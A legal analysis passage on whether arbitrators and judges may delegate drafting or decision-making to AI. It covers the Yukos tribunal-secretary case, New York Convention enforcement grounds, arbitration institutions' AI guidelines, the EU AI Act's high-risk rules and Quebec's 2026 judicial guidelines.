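Courts faced a similar problem with human assistants long before language models. Many tribunals have a secretary, often a younger lawyer, who organises the file and may draft parts of the award. Losing parties sometimes complain that the secretary did the arbitrators' job.

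The best-known example concerns awards that ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul them, arguing among other things that the arbitrators had delegated their powers to the tribunal's assistant. According to Mondaq, the Hague Court of Appeal assumed that the assistant had contributed significantly to the drafting but found no proof that he had taken part in the decisions. The court held that, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a tribunal may choose how much drafting to leave to an assistant, as long as it makes the substantive decisions itself. Courts in France, Germany, England, Switzerland and Belgium have also consistently rejected complaints about tribunal secretaries.

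The Dutch court separated drafting from deciding, while Sheehan treated them as closely connected. An arbitrator who reached her own conclusion and then let a program write the reasons would therefore have a better defence in The Hague than in Montreal. The evidence also differed. Arbitrators can carefully review a draft written largely by an assistant, and Russia could not show that they had failed to do so, whereas the false citations in the Quebec award showed that review had failed.

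### Enforcing an award in another country

A winner may have to collect the money in a different country from the one where the arbitration took place. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries enforce foreign awards and can refuse only on the grounds in Article V. A court may refuse if:

- a party lacked legal capacity or the arbitration agreement was invalid;
- a party had no proper notice or could not present its case;
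- the award goes beyond what the parties submitted to arbitration;
- the choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from the parties' agreement;
- the award is not yet binding, or a court where the arbitration took place has annulled or suspended it;
- the law of the enforcing country does not allow arbitration of the subject; or
- enforcement would be contrary to that country's public policy.

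The list includes neither mistakes of law nor the use of AI. A complaint about delegation fits best under the ground on procedure, which closely resembles the Quebec rule that Sheehan applied. Mondaq's comparison suggests that an award can probably be challenged on this ground if AI produced the essential parts of the legal reasoning.

Parties who have accepted rules for an AI-led arbitration would find it hard to make that argument, because they agreed to drafting by AI. They might still invoke public policy in a country that requires arbitrators to be natural persons. A court there would have to decide whether a human signature is enough when the human did little else.

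### What the arbitration guidelines allow

Arbitration bodies have issued their own guidelines on AI. These generally bind an arbitrator only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them, but a court could treat them as evidence of what parties expect. Mondaq compares five:

| Guidelines | Limits on the arbitrator |
|---|---|
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators | Should not relinquish decision-making powers to AI, and remains responsible for the decision |
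| Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center | Must not delegate any part of the personal mandate |
| American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) | Must not delegate reasoned judgment, and must keep authority over the evaluation |
| Vienna International Arbitral Centre | Must keep full authority over the decision-making process |
| SCC Arbitration Institute, Stockholm | Must not delegate the decision or let AI replace the decision-making process |

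All five texts leave room for AI to help with tasks such as research, and the AAA-ICDR guidance encourages arbitrators to use it. They differ most over drafting. Suppose an arbitrator decides for the claimant, writes three lines of notes, and has a language model turn them into ten pages of reasons. The Stockholm text may permit this because she has not delegated the decision. The Silicon Valley text forbids it if writing reasons is part of her personal mandate. Under the AAA-ICDR guidance, the answer may depend on whether the model only expanded her notes or added reasons she had not thought of.

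Suppose the model proposes the result, and the arbitrator reads its draft and agrees. Because she could have refused, she can say she kept full authority, as the Vienna text requires, even if she didn't use it. According to Mondaq's summary, the guidelines set no minimum for what an arbitrator must read or work out before accepting a draft.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the provider of an AI system, usually the company that develops it, and fewer on the organisation that uses it. The strictest duties for permitted systems apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

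Point 8(a) of that annex covers systems intended to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, limits the latter to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. The recital also excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, and states that final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity".

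A system on the list can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
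- prepare for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Software like the Chinese programs that warn when a judgment deviates from similar cases might qualify under the third condition, if it ran only after the judge had reached her decision and somebody properly reviewed each warning.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve the output, because classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. A provider also cannot avoid it by splitting a tool into harmless-looking modules if their combined output materially influences a decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret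 the Act authoritatively.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. People must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. These requirements overlap with meaningful control, since they concern a person's ability to check the output and decide otherwise. But Article 14 does not require evidence that judges actually reject a system's wrong answers, which is the kind of evidence Ben Green wants before an agency adopts a tool.

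The duties for standalone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027.

### A tool like HYPO under the Act

Suppose a company sells a modern version of HYPO that finds precedents, outlines arguments for both sides and reports which side has the stronger argument. Its treatment depends on the user the company has in mind:

| Intended user | Does point 8(a) cover it? | Could Article 6(3) exempt it? |
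|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | No | No exemption needed |
| Judge | Yes | Possibly if it only lists precedents; probably not if it also compares the two sides |
| Arbitrator | Probably, because an award has legal effects | As for a judge |

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines exclude lawyers' tools from the high-risk category because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. Treating the same program differently when a lawyer uses it makes some sense, because the lawyer has an opponent who can attack a poor argument. But the exclusion also means that the high-risk duties do not apply to the research tools that produced many of the fabricated citations in court filings.

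The exemption most likely to matter to a judge or arbitrator is the one for preparatory tasks. A bare list of cases is preparation for her own analysis, although the order of the list can influence that analysis. In its three-ply arguments, HYPO interprets the precedents and applies them to the facts, which is close to what point 8(a) describes. Its statement about which side is stronger comes closer still to suggesting a result. The draft guidelines allow the exemption only if the preparatory function is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of a case.

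The rules cover an individual arbitrator slightly less clearly than they cover a judge. Recital 61 refers to dispute resolution "bodies", which plainly includes an institution that supplies a tool to its arbitrators but may not include a single arbitrator who buys a subscription. Point 8(a) is not limited to bodies.

General chatbots are harder to classify because the Act's categories depend on the purpose the provider intended, and a provider that sells a chatbot for everyday writing has not necessarily intended it for judging. An arbitrator in Europe who secretly asked it to write an award might therefore be using a system that its provider never had to prepare for that task. Article 25 can transfer the provider's duties to whoever gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose. This rule could affect a court that adopted a chatbot for drafting judgments, but would be difficult to enforce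 against one arbitrator working alone.

### Quebec's guidelines for its judges

Quebec's courts have since addressed their own judges' use of AI. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision had cited nonexistent case law. Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* reports that the episode made rules more urgent. The chief justices of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Quebec and the municipal courts signed common guidelines on 31 August and released them on 4 September.

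The Quebec Superior Court's guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, are recommendations and do not apply to arbitrators. They advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence, determining the outcome or writing any part of the analysis in a judgment. Judges may consider using it to correct the language of their own texts, but not of draft judgments. They may also use it to arrange facts they have already identified into a chronology, to summarise a document without interpreting it, and to find information in a specific document. In each case they must check the result against the source.

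A program may help to report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge should decide which parts are relevant or credible. This distinction will often be hard to apply, because even a summary requires some choice of what to include. A program that summarizes three hours of testimony in one page has already left out most of what the witness said.

The guidelines would clearly discourage using a language model to write HYPO-style arguments. Whether they would permit searching for precedents is less clear, because they describe a permitted source as a specific document that the judge gives to the tool, not a large collection of judgments. HYPO itself is not generative AI, so the guidelines would not cover it, even though it analyses the law.

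An optional checklist at the end addresses the order of work more directly than the arbitration guidelines do. A judge using it checks whether she formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its output as a starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier thinking. The Spanish experiment on guilt judgments gives limited support for forming a view first. A judge could use the record to show that the decision was hers. An arbitrator could use one to answer an accusation of delegation, if a court allowed her to disclose it despite the secrecy of deliberations.

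*Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) describes an earlier Superior Court pilot in which some 20 judges could use AI in a closed environment for research, translation and draft judgments, but not to decide cases. The 2026 guidelines are stricter about drafting, and cite the lack of a secure tool that the courts have authorised and deployed as one reason for caution.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the substance of the guidelines but objects that they tell judges what to avoid without teaching them how to use AI safely. Vernier (2026) reports in *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire* that Shniger would have preferred compulsory training before judges use the tools. Shniger also thinks that limiting AI to neutral summaries wastes its ability to spot inconsistencies. A judge who had finished her own analysis could, for example, ask a program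 to look for contradictions between her draft and the testimony. The guidelines advise against this because she would be giving the program a draft judgment and asking it to help assess the evidence.
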